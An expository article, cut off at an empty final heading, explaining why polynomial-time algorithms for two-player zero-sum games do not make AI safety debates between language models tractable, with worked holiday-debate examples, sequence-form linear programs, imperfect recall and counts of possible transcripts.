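# Why efficient algorithms for zero-sum games do not solve text-sized debates

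## Debate as a zero-sum game, and three ways to write a game down

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot find or check without help. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, usually a person, who picks the winner. The proposal is part of scalable oversight, the study of how weaker overseers can train and check stronger systems. Its supporters hope that training both systems to win will lead them to give true answers, because each faces an opponent with a strong incentive to expose its false claims.

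A debate is a two-player zero-sum game because one debater wins exactly when the other loses, and computer scientists have fast algorithms for such games. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) cites a related result as weak evidence that training can find good strategies for the debaters. The result is that equilibria of Stackelberg games, in which one player moves first and the other responds, can be computed in polynomial time. The paper adds that this holds for games laid out as a table, which its debate game is not. This matters because the algorithms are fast relative to the size of the written-out game, and nobody can write out all the debates that two systems could hold in English.

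### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic version. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the transcript (the full sequence of statements), then decides who won. The judge can simply be told to pick whichever debater "said the most useful true thing". The debate takes place during training, and afterwards a user can ask for an answer without a debate.

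Irving and colleagues use the question of where to go on holiday as their running example. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans to Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may flip at each statement, and the debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. By then the judge has read a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues hope that a path chosen by two strong opponents is good evidence about the whole tree. Their hope rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they acknowledge that only experiment can settle whether this holds in a given setting.

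Each debater maximises its own probability of winning. The two probabilities add up to one, so subtracting a half from each makes them add up to zero without changing how either side should play. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, criticises the 2018 paper for mentioning this zero-sum aspect without formalising or analysing the game. The criticism is a little harsh, since the 2018 paper proves a theorem about which questions optimal play can settle. But the paper relies mainly on the hope that self-play (training a system against copies of itself) will find optimal play.

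### Strategies and equilibrium in a debate of two statements

Cut the holiday debate down until it fits on a page. Alice may recommend only Alaska or Bali, and Bob may raise only one of two objections, that the place is too cold or that the passport will be late. The traveller lives in the United States, so the passport objection fails against Alaska, and nobody believes that Bali is cold. Against Alaska the cold is a fair objection, though the judge may remember that the summers there are mild. Suppose that Alice's chances of winning are these:

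| | Bob: "too cold" | Bob: "passport" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: "Alaska" | 0.4 | 1 |
| Alice: "Bali" | 1 | 0 |

The game tree starts at a node where Alice speaks. Each of her possible statements is a branch leading to a node where Bob speaks. Bob has two options at each of his nodes, so the tree has four leaves in total. Each leaf is a finished transcript with its verdict (here a chance of winning).

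If Bob hears Alice before he replies, he answers Alaska with the cold and Bali with the passport, so Alice does best to say Alaska and wins with probability 0.4. If the two speak at once, Bob is at one of his two nodes but doesn't know which. Game theorists call such a group of indistinguishable nodes an information set. Irving and colleagues consider simultaneous statements as a way to remove any advantage in going first or second, but they warn that the resulting game may be noisier or harder to learn. They also note that a debater's limited capacity can make a fully visible game resemble one with hidden information.

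A pure strategy is a complete plan that names one action at every information set. When Bob hears Alice first, he has two information sets with two options at each, so he has four pure strategies. One is to raise the cold against Alaska and the passport against Bali. When they speak at once, he has only two. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Both debaters need one in the simultaneous game, because an opponent can exploit any fixed choice. Suppose Alice says Alaska with probability 5/8. If Bob objects to the cold, she wins with probability 5/8 × 0.4 + 3/8 × 1 = 5/8. If he brings up the passport, she wins exactly when she said Alaska, again with probability 5/8. Bob can limit her to the same probability by objecting to the cold with probability 5/8. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Its payoff, 5/8, is the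 value of the game. Alice can win with probability at most 0.4 when Bob hears her first, so hearing her raises his chance of winning by 0.225.

In an approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. If Alice rounds her 5/8 down to 0.6, Bob's best reply is the passport, and her chance of winning falls by 0.025, to 0.6. This looser notion is the relevant one for debate, since Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system will play optimally. They ask separately whether near-optimal play is honest and whether an optimisation algorithm can find it. Only the second question is about algorithms for solving games.

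Suppose the debate has a third statement, in which Alice may answer Bob's objection. She has perfect recall if, when her turn comes, she still knows everything she has seen and done in the game, including which destination she recommended. A debater that rereads the whole transcript before speaking has perfect recall. One that loses the opening statements from memory may have to defend a recommendation it can no longer identify. Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm for two-person zero-sum games that finds a player's best guaranteed strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, provided that the players have perfect recall. They also showed that without perfect recall, even deciding whether a player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for deciding this would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

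### The minimax theorem and the reputation of zero-sum games

The table above generalises. Give Alice one row for each of her pure strategies and Bob one column for each of his, and let M(i, j) be Alice's payoff when she plays row i and he plays column j. If Alice mixes her rows with probabilities P and Bob mixes his columns with probabilities Q, her expected payoff is

M(P, Q) = Σ P(i) M(i, j) Q(j), summed over all i and j.

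John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

max over P of min over Q of M(P, Q) = min over Q of max over P of M(P, Q) = v.

The left side describes the game in which Alice announces her mixed strategy and Bob replies to it, and the right side reverses the order. The two sides are equal, so a player who may randomise loses nothing by revealing the probabilities, as long as the outcome of the random draw stays hidden. The number v is called the value of the game.

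The theorem has two useful consequences. Every equilibrium of the game has the same payoff, so we can predict how well each player does without knowing which equilibrium they will reach. Alice and Bob can also work separately. Alice looks for the P whose worst case is best, Bob does the same for Q, and any such P and Q form an equilibrium. Games in which the payoffs need not cancel lack this guarantee. For example, when two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right, but they crash if each follows a different one.

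Alice and Bob can also work out their strategies separately when those strategies are only approximately optimal. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* (Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2008) defines a pair of strategies as ε-optimal if each guarantees its player a payoff within ε of the game's value to that player. If both use such strategies, Alice receives at least v − ε, and no deviation brings her more than v + ε. She can therefore gain at most 2ε by deviating, and the same holds for Bob.

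The main advantage of zero-sum games here is that they can be solved quickly. Linear programming, the standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, finds optimal strategies in polynomial time. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for general-sum games, where the payoffs need not cancel, even with only two players. Finding an equilibrium in those games is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, and most theorists doubt that these problems have fast algorithms. Irving and colleagues prefer two debaters to many partly because solving "tabular" two-player zero-sum games is in P, the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms, while solving tabular games with more players is in PPAD. This comparison applies only to tabular games, and a debate is not one.

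### What "polynomial time" measures

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the length of its input. That length is the number of symbols needed to write the problem down, so the same computation can count as fast or slow depending on how the problem is written. For example, the schoolbook test for whether a number is prime divides it by every smaller number up to its square root. A 100-digit number can require up to 10^50 divisions. That is only about the square root of the number itself, but the input is just 100 digits long, and every two extra digits multiply the work by ten.

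The size of a game is conventionally measured by writing the game out in full. *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin in Extensive-Form Games* describes the standard setting as one in which the input is the explicit game tree and complexity is a function of the size of the whole tree. A polynomial-time algorithm in this sense is useful to someone who has the whole tree stored, but it gives no bound on running time in terms of the length of a one-page description of the rules.

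### Rules, tree and matrix

In 1994, Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel distinguished between describing a game as a set of rules, as a tree and as a matrix. Each description can be vastly larger than the one before it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a sheet of paper, but its tree contains every legal sequence of moves.

The holiday debate shows both steps on a small scale. Suppose the debaters alternate, hear each other, and choose between two statements at every turn. The rules fit in one sentence however many turns they allow, but each extra turn doubles the number of leaves in the game tree. The matrix grows much faster, because a pure strategy must name a statement for every situation a debater might face, and each extra situation doubles the number of pure strategies.

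| Statements | Leaves of the tree | Alice's pure strategies | Bob's pure strategies | Entries in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 32 | 4 | 128 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^341 | 2^682 | 2^1023, about 9 × 10^307 |

With ten statements, a laptop can go through the tree in an instant, but the matrix has more entries than the observable universe has atoms. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the tree therefore works well for this game, while one that is only polynomial in the size of the matrix is useless.

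A debate between language models is specified by its rules: a length limit, a vocabulary and a judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) similarly describes a debate protocol as rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. The judge is hard to specify. For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose description can be given to a solver. A human judge has no such description, so developers can only show a person transcripts and collect verdicts, or train a model to imitate those verdicts, as the same paper suggests.

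Even when the judge is a program, a game can be much harder to solve if it is given as rules instead of a written-out matrix. Fortnow and colleagues study games like a debate in which each side submits one statement at the same moment and a program scores the pair. In these games, a Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates) computes any entry of the matrix on request and may be exponentially smaller than the matrix. Finding the value takes polynomial time when the matrix is written out. With only the circuit, finding the exact value is EXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Approximating the value is easier, but still cannot be done in polynomial time unless P equals NP. These worst-case results rule out a method that works quickly for every judge, though a particular judge may have regularities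 that a solver can exploit.

### Three tasks that go by the name of "solving"

Solving a debate, in the most literal sense, means writing out a whole equilibrium, with a probability for every possible statement at every information set. Any algorithm that does this needs at least enough time and memory to write down the answer. If the debate has more information sets than a computer's memory can hold, even the best algorithm fails because its output does not fit.

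A debater can argue well without that output by computing each good statement when it is needed, from the transcript so far. Strong Go programs likewise choose a move for the position on the board, without a list of moves for all positions. The algorithm that Fortnow and colleagues give for circuit games is an exact example. It relies on mixed strategies far too long to write out in full, yet the circuit and a short list of the opponent's earlier choices determine each strategy completely, and the algorithm can draw a move from it at random. Playing a strategy can still take a lot of computation even when its description is short. To draw a move, this algorithm calls an NP oracle, an imagined subroutine that answers any NP question in a single step.

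AI developers must also train a policy, in this case a neural network that produces the next statement from the transcript. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that earlier theory largely overlooked this task because it analysed the game for a known judge. They point out that a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. In their model, the debaters know only a class of possible judges. In each round they receive a new question, propose an answer, argue, and learn the verdict but never the true answer. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which debaters who oppose each other cannot learn at all, while debaters who cooperate learn after a constant number of mistakes. So even if the game with a known judge has good equilibria, adversarial training may not reach one.

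The same authors also give a reason why training might succeed even though worst-case results are discouraging. They think it unlikely that any AI, however capable, will solve the worst instances of NP-hard problems, and they attribute the apparent success of systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, to what those systems have learned about the instances found in nature. If they are right, a trained debater could do well on the questions people ask without a procedure for every possible debate. But its success would then depend on the questions and the training, and the polynomial-time theorem for zero-sum games covers neither.

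## How linear programming solves a game given as a tree

In a matrix game, Alice wants the mixed strategy P whose worst case is best. Bob can mix his columns in infinitely many ways, but her payoff is always an average of what his individual columns would give her, and an average is never below the smallest number in it. She therefore has to guard only against his pure strategies. If t stands for the payoff she guarantees herself, her problem is to

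maximise t, subject to

Σ P(i) M(i, j) ≥ t for every column j, summed over all rows i,

Σ P(i) = 1, and P(i) ≥ 0 for every row i.

This program is linear because it only adds its unknowns, t and the probabilities P(i), or multiplies them by known numbers. In the earlier holiday debate, where both debaters speak at once, let a be the chance that Alice says Alaska and b the chance that she says Bali. She maximises t subject to 0.4a + b ≥ t (Bob objects to the cold), a ≥ t (Bob brings up the passport) and a + b = 1. At the best t, both inequalities become equalities, so a = t = 5/8, as before.

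Bob's problem is the mirror image. He wants the smallest cap u on Alice's payoff:

minimise u, subject to

Σ M(i, j) Q(j) ≤ u for every row i, summed over all columns j,

Σ Q(j) = 1, and Q(j) ≥ 0 for every column j.

These two programs are duals: each constraint of one corresponds to a variable of the other. Any guarantee t that Alice can reach is at most M(P, Q), which is at most any cap u that Bob can enforce. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the best t equals the best u. The minimax theorem follows immediately, as von Stengel (1999) shows in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, a survey of linear methods for finding equilibria. Von Neumann and George Dantzig, who developed linear programming, noticed the connection in the late 1940s.

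Duality also makes the answer easy to check. Solvers usually return both solutions, so anyone can compute Alice's lowest payoff over all columns under P and her highest payoff over all rows under Q. If the two are equal, both strategies are optimal, however the solver found them.

### A two-word debate and its matrix

A debate arrives as a tree, though, and somebody has to turn it into a matrix before this program applies. Suppose Alice now argues for Alaska and Bob for Bali, and each may say only two words. They begin by writing an opening word in a sealed envelope. Alice chooses between "glaciers" and "wildlife", Bob between "beaches" and "temples". The traveller opens the envelopes and reads both words out. Alice then replies with "passport" (the traveller's will not arrive in time for Bali) or "crowds". Bob hears her reply and answers "express", for the expedited passport service, or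 "quiet", for the quiet side of the island. Let Alice's chances of winning be these invented numbers:

| Openings | passport, express | passport, quiet | crowds, express | crowds, quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| glaciers, beaches | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| glaciers, temples | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| wildlife, beaches | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| wildlife, temples | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The tree has 16 leaves, one for each number. Alice has one information set for her opening and one for each of the four pairs of openings she may have to reply to. With two options at each of these five sets, she has 2^5 = 32 pure strategies. Bob has one information set for his opening and eight for his reply, because he has also heard Alice's reply by then, so he has 2^9 = 512 pure strategies. The matrix therefore has 16,384 entries, and each of the 16 verdicts appears in it 1,024 times.

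Some of this repetition is easy to remove. A pure strategy in which Alice opens with "glaciers" also specifies the replies she would give had she opened with "wildlife", which she will never need. Dropping such instructions gives the reduced strategic form, in which Alice has 8 strategies and Bob has 32, so the matrix shrinks to 256 entries.

The reduction does not stop the exponential growth, which von Stengel traces to parallel information sets, meaning those that a player's own earlier moves do not distinguish. After opening with "glaciers", Alice needs a reply to "beaches" and a reply to "temples", and each combination of the two replies is a different plan. If Bob had 100 opening words, Alice would need 100 replies for each of her openings, which makes 2^101 reduced strategies, although the tree would have only 800 leaves. Farina (2023), in the MIT lecture slides *Computation of Nash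 equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games*, counts 27 and 64 reduced plans for the two players of Kuhn poker, a toy game with a single round of betting.

### Sequences in place of complete plans

Alice could describe her play far more briefly by giving a probability for each option at each information set. This is called a behavior strategy, and it takes ten numbers in the two-word debate. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall loses nothing by using behavior strategies, because for every mixed strategy there is a behavior strategy that reaches each leaf with the same probability.

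But the payoff is no longer linear. Alice's contribution to reaching the leaf "glaciers, beaches, passport, express" is the probability that she opens with "glaciers" times the probability that she then replies "passport" to "beaches". Both probabilities are unknowns, and a linear program cannot multiply unknowns by each other. In the lecture slides *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, von Stengel changes variables so that the product itself becomes the unknown.

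A sequence is the list of a player's own moves on the way to some node, together with the information sets at which the player made them. Its realization weight is the product of the probabilities of those moves, which is the chance that the player makes all of them if nothing outside the player's control prevents it. In the two-word debate, Alice has 11 sequences: the empty one, two that consist of an opening, and eight that consist of an opening and a reply to one of Bob's words. Bob has 19: the empty one, two that consist of an opening, and two for each of the eight information sets at which he replies. A player with perfect recall never has more sequences than the tree has nodes.

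Alice cannot choose the 11 weights freely. Write x(glaciers, passport | beaches) for the weight of opening with "glaciers" and replying "passport" when Bob has opened with "beaches". Her weights must satisfy

x(∅) = 1,

x(glaciers) + x(wildlife) = x(∅),

x(glaciers, passport | beaches) + x(glaciers, crowds | beaches) = x(glaciers),

x(glaciers, passport | temples) + x(glaciers, crowds | temples) = x(glaciers),

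and two more equations of the same kind for "wildlife". Each information set contributes one equation, in which the weight that arrives there equals the total weight of the moves that leave. The full weight of "glaciers" arrives both after "beaches" and after "temples", because Alice's weights leave out Bob's choices. Her eight longest sequences consequently have weights that add up to 2, so they are not a probability distribution over the leaves.

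In matrix notation, the six equations are Ex = e. The matrix E has one row for each equation and one column for each sequence, its nonzero entries are all 1 or −1, and e is the column (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Bob's weights y satisfy ten such equations, written Fy = f. Every mixed strategy of Alice's yields a vector x ≥ 0 with Ex = e, and every such vector corresponds to some mixed strategy. The six equations and the condition x ≥ 0 therefore describe all her mixtures of the 32 pure strategies.

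The payoffs go into a matrix A with one row for each of Alice's sequences and one column for each of Bob's. A leaf determines one sequence for each player, and the verdict at that leaf goes into the corresponding cell. Of the 11 × 19 = 209 cells, 16 hold a verdict and all the others are zero. Alice's chance of winning is then

xᵀAy = Σ x(σ) A(σ, τ) y(τ), summed over all pairs of sequences σ and τ that end at a leaf.

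This is linear in x when y is fixed, and in y when x is fixed. A debate may also include chance moves, for example if an organiser gives one side a confidential document at random. The solver then multiplies each verdict by the probability of the chance moves that lead to it, and adds the results for leaves that share the same pair of sequences.

| | Full matrix | Reduced matrix | Sequence form |
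|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies or sequences for Alice | 32 | 8 | 11 |
| Strategies or sequences for Bob | 512 | 32 | 19 |
| Payoffs to store | 16,384 | 256 | 16 |

In a game this small, Alice still has fewer reduced strategies than sequences. If Bob had 100 opening words to choose from, she would have 403 sequences but 2^101 reduced strategies.

### The program and its solution

Suppose Alice has fixed her weights x. Bob then looks for the y that minimises xᵀAy subject to Fy = f and y ≥ 0. That is a linear program of its own, and by duality its lowest value equals the highest value of another program: maximise z₀ subject to Fᵀz ≤ Aᵀx. The new unknowns z consist of z₀ and one number for each of Bob's information sets. Bob's minimisation has now become a maximisation, so Alice can choose x and z together:

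maximise z₀, subject to

Ex = e, x ≥ 0, and Fᵀz ≤ Aᵀx.

The inequalities represent Bob's choice of the best reply. At an information set where he speaks last, z can be no larger than Alice's weight times her chance of winning, whichever word he picks. At his opening, z can be no larger than the sum of the z values at all the information sets that may follow "beaches", and likewise for "temples". The value at the top of the tree, z₀, is what Alice can guarantee against Bob's best reply.

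In the two-word debate, the optimal weights are x(glaciers) = 1/3 and x(wildlife) = 2/3, and Alice replies "passport" to "beaches" and "crowds" to "temples". Bob's best answers are "express" to "passport" and "quiet" to "crowds". Alice then wins with probability 17/30 whether Bob opened with "beaches" (1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.4) or "temples" (1/3 × 0.3 + 2/3 × 0.7).

The dual program, which minimises u₀ subject to Fy = f, y ≥ 0 and Eᵀu ≥ Ay, gives Bob's optimal strategy. He opens with "beaches" with probability 4/9. This holds Alice to 4/9 × 0.9 + 5/9 × 0.3 = 17/30 if she plays "glaciers", and to 4/9 × 0.4 + 5/9 × 0.7 = 17/30 if she plays "wildlife". That equals the amount Alice can guarantee herself, so the value of the game is 17/30, a little under 57%.

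To play the solution, Alice turns her weights back into move probabilities. The probability of a move is the weight of the sequence that ends with it, divided by the weight of the sequence that led to the information set. After "wildlife" and "temples", for instance, she says "crowds" with probability x(wildlife, crowds | temples) / x(wildlife) = (2/3) / (2/3) = 1. If the divisor is zero, her own earlier choices keep her from ever reaching that information set, so she can use any probabilities there.

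Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel published the general theorem in 1994. For a two-player zero-sum game given as a tree, with perfect recall for both players, the equilibria, written as realization weights, are exactly the optimal solutions of the linear program above and its dual. The program's size is linear in the size of the tree. In his survey, von Stengel credits I. V. Romanovskii with the first proof, which was published in 1962 but went unnoticed in the English-speaking world for decades. Koller and Megiddo's 1992 polynomial-time algorithm used sequences for only one player and pure strategies for the other, so its program could have exponentially many inequalities, which the algorithm had to generate as needed.

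A program of linear size can still take more than linear time to solve, and in practice general solvers tend to run out of memory first. *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) explains that a standard solver has to store the entire payoff matrix, which can have an entry for every leaf. Competing iterative learning methods can often compute entries from the rules as needed. The paper factors the payoff matrix into two much sparser ones, which made linear programming competitive with the fastest iterative methods on the final betting rounds of poker games. Linear programming can also deliver exact solutions, which those methods cannot. Factoring helps little in a debate with visible statements, because the payoff matrix is already extremely sparse when the players see every move. The difficulty there is the number of transcripts.

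The theorem guarantees an equilibrium, but an equilibrium may contain poor replies to mistakes. Suppose the openings were "glaciers" and "beaches" and Alice wrongly says "crowds". Bob should answer "quiet", which leaves her with 0.6. But the program may also return a solution in which he answers "express" and leaves her with 0.8, because "passport" would have brought her 0.9 and she still has no reason to deviate. This matters for debate because a trained debater will face opponents that make mistakes, and a judge learns more when the debater punishes those mistakes. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, modified the linear programs to exclude such irrational solutions. Others have since added stricter requirements. Ganzfried (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, lists nine such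 refinements with polynomial-time algorithms, including his own. All of these algorithms assume perfect recall and run in time polynomial in the size of the explicit tree.

### A debater that loses its opening

The equations Ex = e rely on perfect recall. Each information set gets one equation because only one sequence of the player's own moves leads there. If Alice forgets her opening move, two sequences lead to the same information set. She must then reply with the same probabilities after both, so the ratio of two weights must equal the ratio of two others. This condition again involves products of unknowns, so the program is no longer linear.

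Language models can become forgetful in this sense. A long debate may overflow the context window (the text a model can read at once), or a developer may cut old statements to save money. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists further reasons to treat AI agents as forgetful. Developers may have an agent discard private data, and several copies of one agent may act without knowing what the others have just done. A debater that handed each of its statements to a separate copy, with no shared transcript, would also be forgetful.

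Their example is a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and has to pick the same side again when kicking. The same thing can happen in a debate. Suppose Alice names either Alaska or Bali as a destination in her opening statement, and names one again in her closing statement, when the opening is no longer in her context. Bob prepares a sealed objection to one of the two places. Alice wins only if she names the same place both times and Bob has objected to the other one.

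If Alice remembers her opening statement, she can toss a coin to choose a place, name it both times and win half the time whatever Bob does. If she forgets it, she has to randomise separately at each statement. Suppose she says Alaska with probability a in the opening and b in the closing. She then wins with probability ab when Bob attacks Bali and (1 − a)(1 − b) when he attacks Alaska, so the most she can guarantee is 1/4, at a = b = 1/2. Yet Bob cannot hold her below 1/2, because she can always name the place he is less likely to attack both times. Whatever strategies they use, either Bob can do better by changing how he attacks or Alice can do better by naming one place both times, so the game has no equilibrium in behavior strategies. Tewolde and colleagues show that even deciding whether a game with a forgetful player has such an equilibrium is computationally hard.

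A developer could restore the equilibrium by tossing the coin before the debate and leaving the result in Alice's prompt. Finding the best strategy would still be NP-hard, and Koller and Megiddo showed that the problem becomes even harder when both players forget. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* that this harder case is complete for Δ₂ᴾ if each player can coordinate their own moves in advance, as with the coin, and for Σ₂ᴾ if they randomise separately at each information set. Most theorists believe that both classes contain problems harder than anything in NP.

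*Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, by Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, proves that finding the best strategy is NP-hard even in a game with one forgetful player and no chance moves. The proof encodes a logical formula as a game. The player makes a series of choices that pick out one clause, forgets them, and then has to assign truth values to the variables in that clause without knowing which clause it is. A variable belongs to the same information set in every clause where it occurs, so the player's answers form one assignment for the whole formula. To do as well as possible, the player must find an assignment that satisfies every clause, which is a standard NP-hard problem. A debater whose copies face questions on separate points has a similar task, since it must fix in advance a set of answers that is consistent whichever questions come up.

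Milder forgetting makes only part of the problem easier. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) studies players whose memory lapses can all be traced to forgetting their own moves, as when a debater loses its opening statement. Such a player can compute a best reply to a known opponent in polynomial time, but finding the strategy with the best worst case is still NP-hard. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm for forgetful games that approximates the products of unknowns and searches through the remaining possibilities. The search can take exponentially many steps in the size of the game, although it handled randomly generated games beyond toy size within a few minutes.

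Carminati and colleagues take a different route and convert the forgetful game into an equivalent one with perfect recall. The compact version of their conversion has size at most of the order of

|H| (b + 1)^(w + 1),

where |H| is the number of nodes in the original tree, b the largest number of options at any node, and w a measure of how much a player can forget. In card games with a few options at each turn, a small w keeps this manageable. In a debate b is the number of possible statements, so even a little forgetting is expensive. They also prove, under a standard assumption about the hardness of logical problems, that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on b altogether.

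These are worst-case results, and a particular debater may forget things without harm. In the two-word debate, Alice can safely forget her own opening, because her best reply depends only on Bob's. But nobody can count on that before solving the game. The simple way to keep the 1994 theorem applicable is to let each debater reread everything it has seen and said, including any private notes it acted on.

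### Backward induction when every statement is visible

The linear program isn't always necessary. After the envelopes are open, nothing in the two-word debate is hidden, and one can solve the rest from the end. Take the openings "wildlife" and "temples". If Alice says "passport", Bob answers "express" and leaves her with 0.5. If she says "crowds", he answers "quiet" and leaves her with 0.7, so she says "crowds" and this position is worth 0.7 to her. The same steps for the other pairs of openings give a table with only four entries:

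| | Bob: "beaches" | Bob: "temples" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: "glaciers" | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Alice: "wildlife" | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Backward induction starts at the leaves and gives each node the highest value among its children if Alice speaks there, and the lowest if Bob does. If every statement in a debate is visible, as when debaters take turns in Irving and colleagues' basic version, the procedure reaches the root. It handles each node once, so it takes time linear in the size of the tree, and it yields an optimal strategy for each side without randomisation.

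It stops at the sealed openings, because Bob's better word depends on how likely Alice is to have written "glaciers", and her better word depends on his choice, so neither can be worked out first. The linear program solves for both at once, and here it needs only the table of four entries. If Alice had announced her opening first, Bob could have chosen his word in response and held her to 0.4, whereas she would have reached 0.7 if he had gone first. The value with sealed openings, 17/30, lies between the two.

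Private information can block backward induction throughout a debate. Suppose Bob has a weather report that Alice has not seen. When he praises the beaches, what she should infer depends on what he would have said if the report were different. Her information sets therefore connect parts of the tree that belong to different reports, so the solver cannot solve those parts separately. It needs the linear program for the whole game, whereas in the two-word debate it could split the tree into pieces once the envelopes were open.

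A developer who wants a debater that never randomises can still avoid the linear program, provided that the game has no chance moves. Hansen and colleagues show that a player with perfect recall can then find its best pure strategy in linear time. Their method treats the opponent as if it could see every move. This doesn't change the result for a pure strategy, because an opponent choosing its best reply to a fixed plan already knows what it will face. In the two-word debate, Alice's best pure strategy is to open with "wildlife", which guarantees her 0.4, the same as if she had spoken aloud. If an organiser deals out Bob's weather report at random, the method no longer works, because finding the best pure strategy in games with chance moves is NP-hard.

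Backward induction and the linear program both take the verdicts as input, so someone has to judge the transcripts first. This took 16 judgements for the two-word debate, and a longer debate would need one judgement for every possible transcript.

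## How many nodes the tree of a text debate has

A short calculation gives the number of possible transcripts in a debate held in ordinary language. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens and a statement has m of them, a debater can make V^m different statements, because every position can hold any of the V tokens. With k statements in the debate, the tree has

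(V^m)^k = V^(mk) = V^n

leaves, where n = mk is the length of the transcript in tokens. It makes no difference to this count whether the debaters take turns or speak at once. Hiding a statement changes the information sets, but the tree keeps the same leaves.

Suppose V is 50,000 and Alice and Bob each make three statements of 150 tokens. Then n is 900. Since 50,000 is about 10^4.699, the tree has about 10^(900 × 4.699) = 10^4229 leaves. One more statement multiplies this by 50,000^150, or about 10^705. Doubling the transcript to 1,800 tokens squares the number, giving 10^8458. Letting the debaters stop early barely changes the count, because full-length statements outnumber all shorter ones combined by almost 50,000 to one. Nearly all the nodes are leaves, with about 10^705 finished transcripts for every node at which somebody still has to speak.

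### The example compared with published debates

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is small by current standards. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 50,272 tokens for the OPT models of 2022 and 201,088 for the gpt-oss models of 2025. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists 129,280 for DeepSeek-V3 and 248,320 for the 2026 model Qwen3.5-4B. These totals can include a few reserved entries that never appear as text.

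The length of 900 tokens is realistic. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates of three rounds in which each debater could write 150 words per round. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also used three rounds but told debaters to stay within 100 words, so that human judges would keep paying attention. To convert words into tokens, one can use the rate of 4/3 tokens per word from *Auto-Arena* (2024), a method for evaluating language models by letting them debate each other. The numbers of leaves are then roughly these:

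| Six statements of | Tokens in all | V = 50,000 | V = 129,280 | V = 248,320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words (Carro and colleagues) | 800 | 10^3759 | 10^4089 | 10^4316 |
| 150 tokens (the example) | 900 | 10^4229 | 10^4600 | 10^4856 |
| 150 words (Khan and colleagues) | 1,200 | 10^5639 | 10^6134 | 10^6474 |

The table leaves out the private reasoning that many debaters write before they speak, since neither the judge nor the opponent reads it. The length of the transcript affects the number of nodes more than the size of the vocabulary does. A vocabulary five times as large adds about 15% to the exponent, while a transcript 50% longer adds 50%.

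Much shorter debates have the same problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a critic argued against its solutions. In their simplest debate the critic spoke once, and the tightest limit they tried was 50 words. That limit, about 67 tokens, still allows about 10^315 different critiques of a single solution. They also warn that word limits can keep the critic from explaining an objection clearly, which restricts how far a developer can shorten the statements.

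### What the linear program would have to contain

The sequence form needs a verdict for each of the 10^4229 leaves. If Alice speaks first and the debaters take turns, there are about 10^3524 possible five-statement transcripts before Bob's last statement. Each transcript is a separate information set, so it adds an equation to the program. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so storing the verdicts at one per atom would take about 10^4149 universes.

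The 1994 theorem still holds for this game, and the program is still linear in the size of the tree. But any method that reads each verdict once, including backward induction, takes at least 10^4229 steps. A running time proportional to the size of the tree is therefore as impractical as one proportional to its cube. Hazan (2023), in *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, a talk about large games, makes the same count by raising the size of the dictionary to the power of the number of words written. He adds that none of the algorithms in his own book on solving games are useful for this one.

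If each verdict takes one byte, a petabyte of storage can hold the verdicts for all 1.25 × 10^14 transcripts of three tokens, but not for the 6.25 × 10^18 transcripts of four. The debate could therefore be at most three tokens long, or about two words in total for both debaters.

### Counting complete plans

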